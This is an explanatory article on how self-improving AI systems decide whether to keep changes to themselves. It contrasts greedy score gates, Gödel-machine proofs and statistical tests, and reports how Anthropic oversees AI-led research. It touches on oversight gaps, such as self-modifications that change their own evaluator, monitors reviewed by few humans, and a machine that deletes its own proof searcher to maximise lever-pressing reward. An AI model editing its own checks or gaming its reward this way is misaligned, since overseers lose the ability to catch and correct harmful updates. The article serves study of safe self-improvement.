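# Statistical Tests in Place of Proofs for Accepting Self-Improvements

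## Deciding whether a self-improving system should keep a change

A self-improving system is a computer program that alters parts of itself to do its work better. These parts may be written instructions, code, a library of stored procedures or the numerical weights of a neural network. Many such systems now run on large language models, which can write changes to the systems' own instructions and code. Some changes help, others do nothing, and a few do damage, so the system needs a rule for deciding which to keep.

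Early theory required a mathematical proof that the change is an improvement. The systems built so far run tests instead, and in 2026 several research groups began to ask how far a good test result can be trusted when a program acts on such results hundreds of times with nobody checking.

### The loop and its vocabulary

Self-improving systems all follow much the same process. A proposer, often a language model, suggests a change. An evaluator runs the changed version on a set of tasks and scores it. An acceptance rule, or gate, uses the score to decide whether the changed version replaces the old one. The next proposal starts from whichever version is in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, defines this loop formally. It separates selecting an update, where one option is to change nothing, from committing it, which produces the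 system's next state.

An agent that solves school mathematics problems can illustrate the definitions. Its language model never changes, and only its system prompt, the instructions it reads before each problem, can be edited. Each round, a second language model suggests one edit, and the agent attempts 40 problems under both the old prompt and the new one. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, used this setup with small open models from the Qwen2.5 family.

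The prompt now in use is the incumbent and the edited prompt is the candidate. Each has a utility, which is its true expected score over the whole distribution of tasks that the designer cares about. Nobody observes the utility directly. If $r(c,x)$ is 1 when the agent with prompt $c$ solves problem $x$ and 0 when it fails, the utility $s(c)$ and its estimate from $n$ test problems are

$$s(c)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,[\,r(c,x)\,],\qquad \hat s(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(c,x_i).$$

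Here $P$ is the tested distribution, which the test problems come from. The problems form a held-out set if the process that generates candidates has no access to them.

With 40 problems the estimate is rough. An agent with a utility of 60% will solve 24 of them on average, but the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/40}$, or 7.7 percentage points, so a score of 21 or 27 would not be surprising. The simplest acceptance rule, the greedy rule, doesn't account for this error. Under it, the system accepts a candidate whenever $\hat s(\text{candidate})>\hat s(\text{incumbent})$, even if the lead is a single problem.

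A gate can make two kinds of error. It can accept a candidate whose utility is no higher than the incumbent's, which is a false acceptance, and a harmful one if the utility is strictly lower. It can also reject a candidate that is better, which is a missed improvement. The gate's power is the probability that it accepts an improvement of a given size.

Some arithmetic shows how the two errors pull against each other. Suppose one edit is worthless: on a tenth of problems only the new prompt succeeds, on another tenth only the old one does, and on the rest they agree. Suppose a second edit is worth 5 percentage points, because the new prompt alone succeeds on 12.5% of problems and the old one alone on 7.5%. On 40 problems the chances of acceptance are roughly these:

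| Rule | Worthless edit | Edit worth 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: any lead at all | 43% | 70% |
| Lead of at least 5 problems | 5% | 18% |

The greedy rule accepts the worthless edit nearly half the time. The stricter rule rejects almost all such edits, but it also rejects most real gains of this size. Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the evaluator needs more test problems or a less noisy comparison.

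### Proof, evidence and what an error costs later

A gate could require either a proof or a statistical test. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only after proving from its axioms that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. Such a proof doesn't depend on a lucky sample, but its conclusion may be wrong if an axiom is false. A test provides a weaker guarantee. At best, it shows that if the candidate were no better than the incumbent, a result this good would occur at most, say, one time in twenty, and this applies only to tasks drawn in the same way as the test tasks.

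An error rate of one in twenty is often good enough for a single decision about an ordinary product. A self-improving system is a harder case because each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next. If the agent with a utility of 60% accepts a harmful edit that lowers it to 55%, a later candidate at 57% counts as an improvement. Even a perfect gate would accept that candidate if it compared only with the current version, although the candidate is worse than the prompt the run began with.

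Chen and colleagues describe how an update that an agent keeps can change which updates it later considers, where they come from and how much authority they carry. A series of choices that each looked sensible can therefore still add up to drift. Reversing a faulty update is also harder than restoring an old file, because other parts of the system may have already copied it or built on it. Most of the work in their survey deals with accepting updates and containing them locally, and they found little evidence on how to repair whatever has copied or built on a bad one.

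In ZayxShawn's testbed these dangers are mild. The proposer is a separate model that the edits never touch, so a bad edit only lowers arithmetic accuracy somewhat, and a later edit can remove it. A bad edit is more dangerous when it changes the proposer or the evaluator. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added that it was not there yet. In such a process, an undetected mistake in one generation would affect the design of the next, and possibly its evaluation.

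### The greedy rule in practice

Most published self-modifying agents use the greedy rule, which keeps a change if the score went up, or something close to it. ZayxShawn reviewed the better-known ones, including Voyager, which collects skills as it runs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. All of them select changes by a measured score, and according to this review, none treats acceptance as a statistical decision. Some add a second validation set, a task-specific filter or occasional human review, but the rule that runs unattended every round is still the greedy one.

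Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe the same habit in agents that edit a skill document, a file that holds their workflow and rules for using tools. They also object that an aggregate score can rise while the agent loses abilities. For example, an edit that solves five new problems but breaks four counts as a gain of one. Wang, Xia and colleagues and ZayxShawn each propose a replacement gate, so they have a reason to portray current practice as crude. But ZayxShawn names the systems, which makes the charge easy to check, and the preprint's own experiments found that a large share of the greedy rule's acceptances were false.

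Several alternatives to the greedy rule were proposed in research papers in the autumn of 2026. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compares the greedy rule with paired significance tests, a rule that picks a winner on half the tasks and confirms it on the other half, and Bayesian rules that weigh a measured gain against what earlier candidates turned out to be worth. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires the lower end of a confidence interval, not just the average, to clear a margin that matters in practice. This can screen out gains that are statistically significant but too small to be worth having, as well as large gains measured on too few tasks to be conclusive. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds a limit on how much performance the system may lose on tasks it already handles.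 These proposals do not show that the people who run such agents have changed how they accept updates.

### Who decides at the AI developers

The agents above change a prompt or some code around a fixed model, usually without a person approving each step. At the companies that train the largest models, AI systems do a growing part of the research, but people still run the process. The fullest public account of this concerns Anthropic.

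In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how far Claude takes part in its AI research and development. Claude "leads" 26% of the work, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Work counts as led by Claude at AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. The 26% figure was for August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the measured work had reached AL5. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July. Claude then investigated how people and models had carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so the evaluator came from the same model family as the system it evaluated.

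The index also measures who does the work, not who decides to keep the result. A person who supervises an AL4 task may study the output closely or approve it with little scrutiny. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, about 50 of which go to human reviewers. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour and do not judge whether a change improves a model, but the figures show how limited human attention already is. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position has an obvious motive to let an automatic gate take over some of the approvals.

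An outside check followed in November. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express's summary in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers remain in control and much of the speed-up comes from their using AI as a research assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of these conclusions matched his own, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He read METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most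 important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can verify only part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Decisions at this level do not look much like a statistical test. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI assistance doubles the pace of capability progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the doubling threshold. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it based this on its overall rate of progress and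 what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for its newest released model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had said that that model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true. They rest on judgement and forecast, with no stated error rate.

Later that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement and called for embedded outside evaluators. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on more capable successors, so a new version could not immediately help propose the next changes in the loop. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic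 can audit such a pause and that the company itself draws the line between capability work and the exempt safety work. OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to the Indian Express. If OpenAI meets that target, the question of who or what approves a change will apply to the largest systems within a couple of years.

### Four questions for any acceptance rule

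Anyone relying on a gate should know exactly what a pass means. It may mean that the candidate is better, better by some useful margin, or merely not much worse. The guarantee may also cover only a single decision and not the whole run. The gate in *PACE*, for example, limits the chance of a false acceptance for each candidate, but ZayxShawn states that it gives no such limit for the run. Chen and colleagues separate evidence that an update works from evidence that it is safe and authorised, and a high score supplies only the first.

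The certificate holds only for the kind of task that was tested. Results on forty school mathematics problems support a claim about school mathematics. The test did not measure whether the edited agent also writes sound code, or stays within its instructions when a user gives it access to a bank account.

It is hard to tell how long a test result stays valid. Each result compares one candidate with one incumbent on one set of problems at one moment. The next accepted edit changes the agent, users may bring different work, and a test set that has already guided fifty choices is no longer an independent check.

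Every comparison uses up evaluations, and a strict acceptance rule also rejects some real improvements. In the example above, the rule that kept out nearly all the worthless edits also rejected the five-point gain about four times in five.

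## What the Gödel machine's proof requirement guarantees

A machine that has only one life in which to earn rewards from its surroundings would find it almost impossible to test which program earns the most over that life. Measuring one program's total reward would take the whole life and leave no time to try another. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, replaced the test with a proof that the machine can expect more reward by rewriting its code now than by carrying on as it is.

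### From axioms to a rewrite

The machine runs a program $p$, the incumbent, which has two parts. One part interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs. Both may start out poor, and the machine can rewrite both. The proof searcher also writes a second program, *switchprog*, which would overwrite some or all of $p$. The code that *switchprog* would install is the candidate.

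The designer chooses the utility function. Its typical form is the expected reward from now until the end of the machine's life:

$$u(s,Env)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s,Env\Big].$$

Here $s$ is the machine's complete internal state, $Env$ is the state of its surroundings, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution that governs how the environment reacts. This quantity is much broader than the mathematics agent's expected score on one kind of problem.

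The proof searcher reasons from axioms that the designer writes into $p$:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's state. One of them might specify that the pointer to the next instruction moves up by one unless the program jumps.
- Environment axioms restrict how inputs can depend on the machine's earlier outputs. A weak axiom might assume only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution. A strong one could fix every future input.
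- Initial-state axioms give the starting contents of memory, including $p$ itself. This isn't circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
- Utility axioms define $u$. Related axioms put a price on every instruction, so time spent looking for proofs counts against the machine.

Schmidhuber adds the standard axioms of arithmetic and probability theory.

Listing all possible proofs in order of length would take time exponential in the length of the proof sought. The searcher instead runs short programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, that write proofs. Only six instructions can alter a proof in progress, and none of them can insert an incorrect theorem. Each technique $w$ has a prior probability $P(w)$, which is higher for shorter programs. In phase $i$ the searcher runs every technique with $P(w)\ge 2^{-i}$ for at most $2^iP(w)$ steps, so the time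 limit for each technique doubles with each phase. If technique $w$ finds a proof in $f$ steps, the search takes on the order of $f/P(w)$ steps.

The factor $1/P(w)$ doesn't grow with the problem's difficulty, but it can be enormous. If the language has 50 equally likely instructions and the technique is 20 instructions long, the factor is $50^{20}$, or about $10^{34}$. The machine could rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it would first have to find a proof that the faster searcher is worth installing.

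The search ends when a proof arrives at a target theorem, which has the form

$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit=1),\,Env(t_1)]\;>\;u[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit=0),\,Env(t_1)].$$

The left side of the inequality covers the case where the machine starts *switchprog* at time $t_1$, and the right side covers the case where it keeps running $p$, which goes on searching. Once the inequality is proved, a built-in routine checks that $t_1$ is still in the future, sets the bit to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed and hands control to *switchprog*. The machine has no other way to start a rewrite. Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version with $\ge$ in place of $>$, which still rules out harmful changes but accepts changes that make no difference.

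### Why the proof covers later rewrites

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, Theorem 4.1 in the paper, states that starting the current *switchprog* has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This holds for any utility function that the designer can formalise, assuming that the axioms are consistent. The theorem addresses the concern that the machine might accept the first small improvement and miss a larger one, which arises because the target theorem appears to compare only two programs.

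The proof takes one paragraph because the target theorem already contains the conclusion. Keeping $p$ also keeps the proof searcher running, so the value of keeping $p$ includes the value of whatever the searcher would find later. Suppose a *switchprog* would delete the searcher and earn 110 over the rest of the machine's life, while $p$ without any rewrites would earn 100. If the searcher is about to find a program worth 200, keeping $p$ is worth nearly 200, and a machine with true axioms cannot prove that the switch is better, even though a greedy comparison of 110 with 100 would favour it.

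The same argument covers what happens after a rewrite, because the sum of rewards runs to the end of the machine's life and so includes the effects of whatever the new code does, including further rewrites. If a change would raise reward today but lead to a ruinous rewrite next year, its utility already accounts for that later loss. The machine therefore needs no separate proof that it is improving its way of improving itself. It also cannot swap its goal for one that promises easy rewards, because it has to judge a new utility function by the old one. Schmidhuber notes that the machine may even delete its proof searcher, along with other time-consuming software, in an environment that gives the most reward for pressing a lever as fast as possible forever.

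"Globally optimal" is a strong name for this result, because the theorem only compares the rewrite with what $p$ would otherwise have done, which depends on the initial searcher and the time available. If a much better program exists but $p$ would never have found it, the machine can accept a mediocre one and still satisfy the theorem.

### Proofs about an uncertain world

A machine that demands proof can still work in a world that involves chance, because its utility function is an expected value. If the axioms give one bet a 60% chance of winning and another a 50% chance at the same stakes, the machine can prove that switching to the better bet raises its expected reward. The proof remains correct even if the better bet then loses ten times in a row. In one of Schmidhuber's sample theorems, the machine does not know the distribution of an input, but under every distribution the axioms allow,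 a certain pattern will appear within 15,597 steps with a probability above 0.998.

He extends the idea to unreliable hardware. The expectation must then account for faults in the computer as well as events outside it, and the proof check can also go wrong. He writes that in this case "there is no such thing as a certain theorem", only statements that are true with some probability.

The design requires a formal model of the environment, though the model can be uncertain. Its axioms must also be true. Theorem 4.1 assumes only that they are consistent, but consistent axioms can still misdescribe the environment, and the guarantee then applies to the environment they describe instead of the real one. The proof must also be short enough for the machine to find with the time and memory it has.

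A sorting routine can meet all these conditions. Suppose the machine often sorts lists of 1,000 numbers by selection sort, which repeatedly scans for the smallest number left. This always takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, or 499,500 for such a list. Merge sort, which splits the list and merges sorted halves, needs at most $n\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ comparisons, or 10,000. Both return the same list. Suppose the hardware axioms imply that selection sort uses at least 4 instructions per comparison and merge sort at most 30. Merge sort then saves at least 1,698,000 instructions per list. If installing it takes 5 million instructions, the savings exceed that after three lists.

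To turn this into a target theorem, the machine also needs an axiom implying that at least three more lists will arrive, and a utility function that rewards saved time. It must compare switching with waiting, too. Because the rewrite leaves the proof searcher in place, the machine can still install an even faster routine later. Schmidhuber gives a similar example, in which the machine doubles the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher. He points out that the proof only has to show which option has the higher utility, not the exact utility of either.

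Now suppose the candidate change lowers a neural network's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights. Which value will produce the more accurate network on next year's photographs cannot be determined from the training program's code. It depends on data the machine hasn't seen and on how training behaves in a network with perhaps millions of weights, for which no known theorem gives the answer.

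The machine could train the network both ways and compare the scores. Schmidhuber's design lets it record the observed contents of memory as theorems, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. But this would prove only what the two networks scored on the photographs at hand. To prove a theorem about expected reward, the machine would also need an axiom connecting those photographs with future ones. A better theorem prover wouldn't help, because the machine lacks knowledge of the world.

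### Improvements that have no proof

Even with true axioms and unlimited time, the machine would miss some improvements. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that some true statements are unprovable in any consistent formal system that has a computable list of axioms and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If "this rewrite raises utility" is such a statement, the machine has to ignore the rewrite. Schmidhuber acknowledges that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a target theorem. In those cases, it would never replace its original code. Incompleteness doesn't, however, cause the machine to accept rewrites that fail to raise utility.

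Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular rewrites. It implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Schmidhuber notes that the theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, while a real machine faces a limited number of events in a limited life. A simpler answer is that the machine needs a proof only for the rewrites it makes and can leave every other case undecided. Proofs about particular programs are often possible; for example, merge sort is provably faster than selection sort on long lists.

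*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. It represents one step of self-modification as a computable function $\Phi$ that turns each program into its successor. If a property $P$ and a function $\Phi$ meet certain technical conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor both have $P$ or both lack it. In the paper's example, $P$ is the property of giving an answer on every input, and $\Phi$ restricts a program so that it answers only on input 0.

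Under this $\Phi$ no successor ever has the property, so the example doesn't show that the property's survival is undecidable. The undecidable question is whether the current program has it. Other modifications do make survival undecidable. If the successor answers only where the old program's output is 0, then the property survives only if the old program outputs 0 on all of infinitely many inputs, and no algorithm can settle that for all programs. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can verify a genuinely general AI as persistently safe. His theorem rules out a universal checker, but it leaves open whether a particular system can find a proof for a particular change, and the Gödel machine requires only such a proof.

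### Trusting an equally strong successor

A different problem arises when the successor will itself act on proofs. The current machine can't predict every choice its successor will make, so it needs a general argument that those choices will be good. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, showed why it can't simply argue that the successor acts only on proofs, that what it proves is true, and that its choices will therefore be good.

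Their agent has a default action and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. It takes a suggested action only if the suggestion comes with a valid proof, in a formal theory $T$, that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. Now the agent considers building a successor of the same design, whose proofs use a theory $T'$. From the successor's code it can prove that the successor will either use its default or act on a proof in $T'$. To conclude that such an action really is at least as good, it needs the principle

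$$\Box_{T'}\varphi\rightarrow\varphi,$$

where $\Box_{T'}\varphi$ means that $T'$ proves the statement $\varphi$. In words, whatever $T'$ proves is true.

If $T'$ is the same theory as $T$, this principle makes $T$ inconsistent. When $\varphi$ is the false statement $0=1$, the principle is equivalent to the claim that $T$ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this strength can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Löb's theorem extends this to any statement $\varphi$ by showing that if $T$ proves $\Box_T\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$, then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. An agent that trusted its own theory in this way could therefore prove that every action, even a disastrous one, is at least as good as the default. An agent that uses an ordinary theory such as ZFC, the usual foundation of mathematics, lacks the principle, so its argument for even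 an obviously safe successor fails, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

Fallenstein and Soares also use an informal example, the procrastination paradox, to show the harm of too much trust. An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will still get pressed later, so waiting is fine. Each later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent restricted to ZFC can't justify waiting, so it presses the button.

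One partial solution is to start the agent with a theory $T_7$ that includes the principle for a weaker theory $T_6$, which includes it for $T_5$, and so on down to $T_0$ (ZFC). Each successor uses the next theory down, so the agent can justify seven rewrites and then has to stop. A more promising construction uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which includes the principle for the next, but only for statements that some condition holds at every time step, where a computer can check each step. The condition could be "Up to time $t$, the AI does not destroy the world."

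*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) extends the basic result to environments where installing a successor may fail, for example because a cosmic ray corrupts its code. The agent can still approve the change if the change's expected utility, allowing for failure, is high enough. But the agent must also prove that the successor's proof system is sound, so the obstacle remains.

Probabilistic reasoning might avoid this problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for it. The paper sketches results in which an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to modify itself, given some assumptions about its environment. These results concern stability and do not give the agent a way to decide which improvements to accept. *Understanding Trust* describes them as preliminary and calls the simplest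 one "not very satisfying". Fallenstein and Soares had already noted that an earlier system based on probabilities ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

How much this affects the Gödel machine depends on the rewrite. According to Fallenstein and Soares, their agent is essentially a Gödel machine if it keeps using the same proof-based procedure by default, and target theorems then become very hard to prove. The sorting example may avoid this difficulty, because the old and new versions share a proof searcher and the proof can compare them without assuming that everything the searcher proves is true. If the machine redesigned the searcher, it could not use this shortcut.

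### Progress towards a working machine

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. In 2011, Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published a paper on a family of possible implementations. Schmidhuber ends his original paper by asking which useful theorems a designer should supply as axioms so that the first searcher doesn't have to prove them. Soares pointed to Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can build and program other robots, as an environment simple enough for an agent to prove what it needs to know about installing a successor.

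Schmidhuber's earlier self-modifying learners, built with colleagues in the 1990s, relied on measurement. Their core, the success-story algorithm, checked at intervals whether earlier self-modifications had been followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward, and undid those that had not. The Gödel machine was meant to be more powerful in theory than these learners. But the system in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-authored, is again empirical. It develops coding agents that edit their own code, and the paper presents it as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine.

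### The standard for a statistical rule

If the axioms are true, the hardware works correctly and the machine finds a proof of the original, strict target theorem, then an accepted rewrite has these guarantees:

| Guarantee | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Scope over inputs | The comparison covers everything the environment axioms allow, not a sample of tasks. With an expected-reward utility, some inputs may still turn out worse. The designer can choose a worst-case utility instead. |
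| Scope over time | The comparison counts reward until the end of the machine's life, including the effects of later rewrites. |
| No residual error per step | The probability of a false acceptance is zero for each rewrite, so it is still zero after a thousand of them. |
| Account taken of alternatives | The rewrite has higher utility than keeping the incumbent, including whatever the incumbent's own search would have found later. |

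## Testing one change on held-out tasks

The Gödel machine's target theorem is an inequality between two utilities. A statistical gate tests the same inequality without requiring certainty. Its null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent, and it rejects that hypothesis only if chance would rarely produce results as good as the candidate's.

With $c$ as the incumbent and $c'$ as the candidate, the two hypotheses are

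$$H_0:\ s(c')\le s(c),\qquad H_1:\ s(c')>s(c).$$

The null hypothesis $H_0$ covers both worthless and harmful candidates. Before the test, the designer fixes a significance level $\alpha$, often 5%, which is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a candidate when $H_0$ is true. After the test, the evaluator computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable to the candidate as the one observed if the two versions were equally good. The gate accepts the candidate if $p\le\alpha$, so the chance of a false acceptance for any one candidate is at most $\alpha$.

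### Running both versions on the same tasks

Suppose the mathematics agent solves 120 of 200 held-out problems with its incumbent prompt and 128 with the candidate. If each prompt had its own random set of 200 problems, the 4-point gain would have a standard error of 4.9 points, partly because one set might happen to be easier. If both prompts attempt the same 200 problems, neither can benefit from an easier set. The results might then look like this:

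| | Incumbent solves | Incumbent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate solves** | 110 | 18 |
| **Candidate fails** | 10 | 62 |

The standard error of the gain is now 2.6 points. With separate problem sets, the evaluator would need about 680 problems for each prompt to match that precision.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes pairing as a "free" reduction in variance, because even unrelated models tend to find the same questions hard. If two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but his own formula gives a half.)

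Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in a model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. An evaluator can reduce prediction noise by running each question several times and averaging the results. Miller advises against reducing it by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, because a lower temperature changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between questions.

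### The exact test on the tasks where they differ

The two prompts agree on 172 of the 200 problems, and those problems give no information about which is better. If the prompts are equally good, each of the other 28 is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With $W$ problems that only the candidate solves and $L$ that only the incumbent solves, the p-value is

$$p=\Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(W+L,\tfrac12)\ge W\big]=\sum_{k=W}^{W+L}\binom{W+L}{k}2^{-(W+L)}.$$

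This is the one-sided exact form of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. For 18 against 10 it gives $p=0.092$, so a gate at the 5% level rejects the candidate despite its 4-point lead. A result of 19 against 9 would have passed, with $p=0.044$.

The p-value depends on more than the size of the lead. A candidate that solved 8 new problems and broke none would have the same 4-point gain, but with $p = 0.004$. Wang and colleagues base their gate on this difference and also make losses count for more than wins. If a loss counts $\lambda$ times as much as a win, the candidate's share of wins among the tasks where the two versions differ must be significantly higher than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=2$ the threshold is two thirds, and 18 wins against 10 losses is below it even before allowing for noise.

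Wang and colleagues tested the gate on five benchmarks with four language models, using the same source of edits as the greedy baseline. Final scores rose by 8.73 points on average. A version that compared results task by task but had no significance test gained 6.20 of those points, so most of the benefit came from looking at losses separately. They report the scores without error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining 2.53 points is noise.

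One published model's lead over another can fail such a test. On *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark of research questions that require looking up facts and calculating with them, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%. With 268 questions, the difference was not significant under McNemar's test ($p=0.243$), but a greedy gate would have replaced Gemini Flash with Opus. Opus's lead over GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%, was clearly significant under the same test.

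The coin-toss calculation assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the tested distribution. This assumption is false if one mathematics problem appears in ten languages, since a prompt that fails on the problem in French will probably fail on it in German. When Miller adjusted the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores for related questions, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which consists of translated problems, and tripled on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage.

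The evaluator must also freeze the candidate and fix the number of tasks in advance, then calculate the p-value once. The 5% figure no longer holds if the evaluator stops as soon as the p-value looks good or tests on tasks that have already influenced the candidate.

### Confidence bounds on the gain

The exact test applies only when each version either passes or fails each task. Many evaluators produce graded scores instead, such as an average over several runs. Let $X_i=r(c',x_i)-r(c,x_i)$ be the score difference on task $i$, which lies between −1 and 1 if scores run from 0 to 1. The gate can compute a lower bound that exceeds the true mean gain with probability at most $\alpha$, and accept the candidate if the bound is above zero.

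Two such bounds are Hoeffding's and the empirical Bernstein bound:

$$L_{H}=\bar X-\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}},\qquad L_{EB}=\bar X-\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}}-\frac{14\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Here $\bar X$ is the average difference and $V$ is the sample variance of the differences across tasks. Hoeffding's bound allows for the worst case, in which the two versions' scores differ by a full point, in either direction, on every task. The Bernstein bound uses the measured variance, which is small when the two versions agree on most tasks, but its last term is large when there are few tasks.

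At the 5% level and with the same proportion of wins and losses, the results are:

| Tasks | Wins and losses | Hoeffding bound | Bernstein bound | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18 and 10 | −13.3 points | −11.8 points | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 180 and 100 | −1.5 points | +0.9 points | about 0.000001 |

With 2,000 tasks, the exact test leaves almost no doubt that the candidate is better, but the candidate still fails under Hoeffding's bound. Both bounds are looser than the exact test because they hold for any distribution of independent scores within the stated range. The exact test is the better choice for pass-or-fail tasks. For graded scores, a t-test usually gives a tighter bound than either of these, but it relies on the average being roughly normally distributed.

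### High-confidence policy improvement

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, proposed a gate of this kind well before the current language-model agents. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user chooses a baseline performance $\rho_-$ and an error level $\delta$. The algorithm returns a new policy, the program's rule for choosing actions, only if a lower bound on the policy's expected reward reaches the baseline. The chance of returning a policy below the baseline is at most $\delta$.

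The method works from records of what earlier policies did, so nobody has to deploy an untested policy to evaluate it. It uses importance sampling, which reweights each recorded episode by how much more likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions:

$$\hat\rho=R(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{new}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{old}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

$R(\tau)$ is the total reward of the recorded episode $\tau$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each fraction divides the new policy's probability of taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ by the old policy's. If the old policy showed a visitor a certain advertisement 20% of the time and the new one would show it 60% of the time, that choice triples the episode's weight. Over many steps the weights can become very large, so a few episodes may dominate the average.

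The algorithm runs in three steps:

1. It puts a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It searches for one promising candidate using only the training set. The search favours policies that it predicts will pass the later test.
3. It calculates the lower bound on the test set once. If the bound falls short of the baseline, it returns "No Solution Found".

The split matters because a search over thousands of policies would almost certainly find one that looks good on the data used for the search. Thomas and colleagues point out that testing even two policies on the same data can double the error rate.

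They compared three lower bounds. The first was a concentration inequality from *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), an earlier paper by the same three authors. It resembles the empirical Bernstein bound but cuts off very large values to limit their influence. The second was a t-test, and the third was a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data 2,000 times. In 100,000 simulated trials on skewed data, the concentration inequality produced no errors, while the bootstrap's error rate stayed close to the permitted 5%. Only the concentration inequality provides a strict guarantee, because the other two rely on approximations.

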